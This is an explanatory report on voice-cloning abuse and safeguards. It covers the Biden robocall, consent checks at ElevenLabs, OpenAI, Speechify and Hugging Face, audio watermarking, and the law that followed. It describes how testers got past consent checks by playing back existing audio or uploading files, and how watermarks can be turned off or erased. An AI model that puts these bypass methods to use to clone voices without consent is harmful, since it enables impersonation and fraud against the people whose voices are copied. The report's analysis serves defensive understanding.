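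Shrivastava's article for Forbes attributes the clip to ElevenLabs without giving the evidence. Business Insider's *An actor who found an AI-generated version of her voice* (2023) relies on Forbes for the attribution, so it doesn't independently confirm it. If ElevenLabs could trace any audio to its user, as it had told Twitter, it should have been able to tell whether the clip was made with its software. It didn't report a result, so the ability to trace clips was of little use to Clark.

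The reply also showed how narrow the company's consent rule was. Staniszewski told Forbes that users needed a person's explicit consent if the content could be "damaging or libelous". Descript, by contrast, required the speaker's permission for any clone, regardless of content. Some months after Clark's complaint, ElevenLabs introduced a "voice captcha", in which users recorded a randomly generated word and the system compared their voice with the sample.

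In February 2023, someone published the home address of another actor, Abbey Veffer, along with a clone of her voice saying racist and violent things. The harasser claimed to have used ElevenLabs. The company denied it and called the episode part of an "organized smear campaign", but outsiders could not check either claim.

Evidence of fraud in 2023 was more suggestive than conclusive. The FTC warned that scammers were using cloned voices to pose as relatives in need of money. Recorded Future found criminals discussing the technology and selling cloning as a service, though some of their customers complained about the quality. The security company Symantec had already reported at least three cases of voice-cloning fraud by September 2019, before the beta. None of these sources estimates how much fraud ElevenLabs added.

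The weakness of voice-based identity checks was easier to demonstrate. Cox used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to pass his bank's automated phone check and reach his account information. He was attacking his own account, so the test doesn't show how often criminals succeed. Recorded Future noted that requiring a second form of identification, or having a human on the line, would make the attack much harder.

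### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote" for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and ordered the calls. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, put the number of calls at 9,581 in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). An acquaintance of Kramer's made the recording with ElevenLabs' software, and Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150.

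Investigators first linked the voice to ElevenLabs by analysing the sound. Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, cleaned up the 39-second recording, cut it into 155 pieces and compared its features with those of 122 text-to-speech systems. In *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024), Pindrop's chief executive reported a 99% likelihood that the source was ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". The source could therefore have been a similar system, and Pindrop had a product to promote. But Lyu reached a similar conclusion, and a month later the acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that Kramer had paid him to make the recording.

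ElevenLabs' own detector missed the Biden robocall at first. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that Bloomberg ran the phone recording through the detector and got a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. The result rose to 84% with a version that Pindrop had cleaned up. The company had advertised accuracy above 90%, but a moderator on its support forum said the detector needed the raw file, which a voter who receives a robocall doesn't have.

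ElevenLabs suspended the account after tracing the recording, according to an unnamed source of Bloomberg's, though the company declined to discuss specific incidents. The measures of February 2023 were all in place, but they did not prevent the calls. The magician was working for $150, and having to use a credit card did not deter him. The detector missed the version of the recording that people had, and the ban came after the calls. The voice captcha should have been a real obstacle, since Biden was not there to read a random word, but Bloomberg's report does not explain how the magician got past it or whether it applied to him. The company's rules allowed clones of politicians for obvious parody, but the calls did not fit that description.

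### Fines, an acquittal and a default judgment

On 8 February 2024 the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under existing robocall law, which generally forbids calling homes with an artificial voice unless the recipient consents. In September it fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, which displayed a number belonging to the family of a Democratic organiser who had nothing to do with the calls. Because the fine was for the caller ID, Kramer could have faced the same penalty if he had hired a human impressionist.

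Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC first sought, according to WBUR (2024). CyberScoop reported that the company also had to improve its checks on whether callers own the numbers they display. Ovadya and Whittlestone had pointed to this weakness in 2019.

Kramer admitted arranging the calls, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

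The League of Women Voters and three voters had more success in a civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower. A magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) proposed $2,500 for each voter under federal and state law, tripled to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. A judge later ordered the payments and banned Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. Kramer never answered the complaint, so the court accepted its factual claims as true without a trial. All three voters had realised that the caller wasn't Biden and had voted anyway, but three people who chose to sue are unlikely to be typical of everyone Kramer called.

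Insurance Journal (2025) reported that by December 2025 Kramer was refusing to pay the FCC's fine and planned to defy the court's order. The FCC's penalties and the civil suit targeted Kramer and the companies that placed or carried his calls. ElevenLabs was not a defendant in the suit.

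## Which checks do companies now use, and how well do they work?

Since 2023, developers of voice cloning have restricted their models to a few approved users, sold access through a hosted service, or published open weights. Microsoft has done all three with different systems, so its general view of cloning is hard to infer from its choice for any one model.

### Voice Engine and VALL-E

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers published a paper on VALL-E, which could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. They warned that people might use it to fool voice-identification systems or impersonate a particular speaker, and they released no code or weights. But later that year, programmers using the name Plachtaa trained their own version based on the paper and put the weights online. In 2024, the Microsoft researchers wrote that the company had no plans to put VALL-E 2, the successor to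 VALL-E, into a product or open it to the public.

In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which needs 15 seconds of speech to copy a voice. It limited access to a small group of partners, citing the risk of misuse, especially in an election year. OpenAI had been selling speech from the same model since November 2023, but only in six preset voices, and customers could not add new ones. According to OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2024), professional actors recorded a 15-second sample for each preset voice.

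OpenAI has since relaxed that limit a little. According to its developer guide, *Text to speech*, "eligible customers" can now create custom voices after contacting the sales team. They must supply a sample and a separate recording in which the voice actor reads one of OpenAI's consent phrases. Any API customer can also create a voice from a written description, without a recording, though OpenAI forbids using it to impersonate anyone.

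The sales team is probably a bigger obstacle to casual abuse than the consent phrase. It would have stopped the anonymous 4chan users of 2023, but it would also stop most people who want to clone their own voice for a good reason.

### ElevenLabs and Eleven v4

ElevenLabs kept cloning open to the public. Its user guide describes spreading "awareness about the existence of this technology" as part of its goal, which is close to Lyrebird's 2017 argument.

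The company's newest model, Eleven v4, came out on 28 September 2026. Staniszewski and Dabkowski wrote in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (2026) that v4 speaks more than 90 languages and that a faster version, v4 Turbo, starts talking in about 150 milliseconds. That is quick enough for a live phone call, the use that worried Schneier in 2017. Webrazzi reported in *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026) that v4 can clone a voice from ten seconds of audio. Cloning starts at $6 a month, according to Fora Soft, a software contractor.

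ElevenLabs' pages differ on what the company requires of someone who makes a quick clone. Its technical explainer, *Voice cloning*, describes a "voice captcha" for both of the company's cloning methods. In its step-by-step guide, *Instant Voice Cloning*, users upload at least ten seconds of audio, name the voice, confirm that they have the right and consent to clone it, and click to save, with no captcha. The guide matches what outside testers found in 2025, so it probably better describes what most users see, although ElevenLabs may require the captcha in some cases.

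The rules are much stricter for "professional" clones, for which ElevenLabs trains the model on half an hour or more of speech. The user has ten seconds to read a prompt aloud, and ElevenLabs compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. After five failures, the user has to ask staff for a manual check. ElevenLabs' *Voice Cloning*, a help page, also rules out professional clones of anyone else, even with that person's consent. The other person has to make the clone on their own account and share it. This is stricter than Descript's rule, but it applies to the method an impostor is least likely to need, because someone faking a relative's voice probably has a short clip, which the quick method accepts.

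More large companies now offer hosted cloning. Google's first WaveNet service had a fixed menu of voices, but developers can now copy a speaker through its Gemini API, as described in *Voice replication*. Microsoft sells a service called personal voice, which requires speakers to record a statement giving their name and the company that will use the voice. In the statement they acknowledge "a synthetic version of my voice", so they learn more about what they are agreeing to than they would from reading a random prompt.

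### Chatterbox and VibeVoice

Resemble AI sells hosted cloning too, but in May 2025 it released Chatterbox as open weights under a licence that allows almost any use. It promoted the model as a free alternative to closed services such as ElevenLabs, and directed customers with larger needs to its paid product. Chatterbox has no consent check. It adds Resemble's own watermark to the audio it generates, but users can turn the watermark off.

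Microsoft released VibeVoice in August 2025 to help speech researchers work together. It could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers, and it came with a hidden watermark and a spoken disclaimer. On 5 September, Microsoft said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", and it disabled the code repository. It later reopened the repository without the text-to-speech code.

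Microsoft did withdraw the code after misuse, as reported, but it never described the misuse, so outsiders can't judge how serious it was. Other people had already copied the code and weights, and they kept sharing them after the withdrawal. When Microsoft added a smaller speech model that December, it included prepared voices but no way to add new ones. OpenAI had put roughly the same limit on its preset voices two years earlier.

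### How a consent check works

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) is a useful worked example because it includes the code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, calls its design a "voice consent gate":

1. A language model writes two new sentences. One states consent and names the cloning model. The other is about an everyday subject, such as the weather, and adds a wider range of vowels and consonants.
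2. The speaker reads both aloud. Hugging Face recommends accepting sound only from a microphone, so that nobody can upload an edited file.
3. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text, and the system compares it with the sentences it issued.
4. If the words match, the cloning model starts and uses that same recording as its sample of the voice.

The new sentences guard against the use of old recordings, as Lyrebird's did in 2018. The consent recording is also the sample, so the system can only clone the person who read the statement, and one person can't give consent and then supply a recording of somebody else. Hugging Face also suggests a variant in which the speaker consents to the use of older recordings. This would need an extra step to confirm that the voice in both the statement and the older recordings belongs to the same person.

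Hugging Face admits that the gate is "not foolproof", because another cloning tool could read the required sentence in the person's voice, as it could with Descript's statement. Every check that works by listening to a voice has this weakness. Each company's check therefore depends partly on how hard it is to clone the voice elsewhere, which isn't hard with open weights. Several of Hugging Face's sample sentences name Chatterbox, which shows that a website can put a gate in front of an open model, but someone who downloads the model can leave the gate out.

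### Six products on test

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published the assessment mentioned earlier, which covered six cloning services. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). At ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, they only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

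The other two services had stronger checks. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reported that the researchers got around this by playing existing audio from a computer. It considered only Descript's spoken consent statement somewhat effective. Some news reports therefore counted Resemble AI among five services with easily bypassed safeguards, while Consumer Reports did not include it among the four that had failed to take basic steps.

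Resemble AI replied that it had "robust safeguards" against deepfakes, which seems inconsistent with the playback test. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* summarises a longer answer from ElevenLabs, which listed customer screening, its voice captcha, signed metadata in its audio files and a "No-Go" system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. A blocklist might have stopped the Biden robocall, but it doesn't protect a private person such as the colleague whose voice the researchers cloned.

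The assessment covered a handful of attempts at six companies, so it shows that cloning without consent was easy but not how often people did it. It is also getting old, and at least Speechify has changed since.

In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, addressed a complaint about Speechify to the FTC and state attorneys general. Law students at UCLA prepared it. According to the *Draft Complaint* (2026), Speechify's consumer product by then showed users a script to read but didn't check what they said. Users could also skip the script by uploading a file. The testers cloned President Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to repeat the New Hampshire robocall.

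Eight weeks later, on 23 September, Speechify stopped accepting a typed name and email address as proof of consent in its API for developers. Under the replacement described in Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the speaker reads a single-use phrase, and the system checks both the words and whether the voice matches the sample. Speechify gave developers much less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unchecked cloning "a safety liability". The change does not affect existing clones or the consumer products that the students tested, and there is no evidence that the complaint prompted it.

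| System | Who can clone a voice | Proof of consent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI custom voices | Eligible business customers | Speaker reads a set phrase |
| ElevenLabs, instant | Subscribers, from $6 a month | User's declaration, according to the guide |
| ElevenLabs, professional | Subscribers, from $22 a month, own voice only | Speaker reads a prompt, and the system compares voices |
| Speechify API | Paying developers | Speaker reads a new phrase, and the system compares words and voices |
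| Chatterbox | Anyone who downloads it | None |

### How an audio watermark works

A watermark does its work after a clip exists, when somebody wants to know where it came from. In the simplest textbook version, the software adds a faint secret pattern to the sound. If $x_i$ is the *i*-th sample of the speech, $w_i$ is a secret sequence of $+1$s and $-1$s, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that sets the strength of the mark, the marked sample is

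$$y_i = x_i + \varepsilon w_i$$

To look for the mark, the detector multiplies each sample by the matching term of the secret sequence and takes the average:

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i w_i$$

Ordinary speech is uncorrelated with the secret pattern, so their products mostly cancel out and $C$ is close to zero. In a marked clip, $C$ is close to $\varepsilon$. The leftover noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a clip four times as long has half the noise. The operator must also choose the threshold of $C$ at which the detector reports a mark. A low threshold catches more damaged marks but also flags more genuine recordings.

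Newer systems replace the fixed pattern with two neural networks, one trained to hide a signal and the other to find it. Developers train them on compressed, cropped and noisy copies so that the signal survives such changes.

### ElevenLabs adopts SynthID

Google DeepMind introduced its SynthID watermark for images in 2023 and later extended it to sound. ElevenLabs adopted it in June 2026. Fletcher wrote for the company in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that each file gets its own pattern, which people can't hear but a free online detector can find. ElevenLabs' *Audio Detector* says the pattern sits at frequencies that the rest of the sound masks. The mark is in the sound itself, so it remains when someone strips out the signed metadata.

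ElevenLabs first watermarked speech generated by free users. Cloning requires a paid plan, so this stage probably covered few cloned voices. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, the company planned to extend the watermark to all subscribers and audio products during July.

Fletcher reported that the mark survives trimming, changes of speed and conversion to another file type. He also reported that nobody can copy it onto other audio, which matters because a forged mark could discredit a genuine recording. But these are the company's own test results, and Fletcher gave no detection rates. He also didn't list transmission over a phone line among the changes the mark survives, and ElevenLabs' earlier detector failed on a phone recording in the Biden case.

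Independent tests of other watermarks are less encouraging. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, rebuilt nine published schemes and tested them against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 variations, including ordinary sound editing, physical playback and processing by AI. Many watermarks survived many of the distortions, but no scheme survived them all. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker who knows nothing about the scheme can erase leading watermarks from speech with little loss of sound quality. Its second author, Zeyu Jin, had promised a watermark for VoCo nine years earlier.

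Neither team's results apply directly to SynthID, whose audio code is not public, but they suggest that watermarks are best at identifying clips nobody has tried to disguise. That is still useful, since many people who share a fake didn't make it and have no reason to tamper with it.

### Why a missing watermark proves little

A valid mark is good evidence that a clip came from a particular company's software. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that a recording is real. The clip may have come from ElevenLabs before June 2026, from a company that uses a different mark or none, or from an open model whose user turned the mark off. Editing may also have damaged the mark.

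A listener learns little when a detector finds no mark in a clip. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 clips are fake and that 30% of the fakes carry a mark the detector can read. The detector catches 30 fakes, which leaves 170 clips without a readable mark, 70 of them fake. The chance that one of these remaining clips is fake is 41%, compared with 50% before the check.

### What the law now requires

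Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The marks must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty began on 2 August 2026, though EU lawmakers agreed to allow some extra months for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. ElevenLabs adopted SynthID about five weeks before the duty began, and Fletcher mentioned such laws when describing its benefits.

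The Act's exemption for free and open-source software does not cover Article 50, so publishing a model under an open licence does not remove the duty to mark its output. Enforcing that duty against someone who has altered a downloaded copy will be difficult. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. Article 50 does not require the speaker's consent; data-protection law and national rules on likeness still govern that.

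American law addresses consent more directly but varies by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice against unauthorised use. It can also make a company liable for a tool whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised copies of people's voices. A general cloning service could argue that its primary purpose is legitimate narration or dubbing. The complaint against Speechify relies on this Act, laws in Pennsylvania and Washington State, and the general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. No court has ruled on its allegations.

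State laws may already affect where companies sell voice cloning. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers custom voices only in the United States, except Illinois. It gives no reason in its developer guide, but Illinois has a strict biometric privacy law that covers voiceprints and lets individuals sue.

The federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right over digital copies of their voice and likeness, but it was still before Congress in November 2026. The FTC has banned impersonating governments and businesses since 2024. It proposed extending the ban to impersonating individuals, and Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition asking the agency to resume work on that rule.
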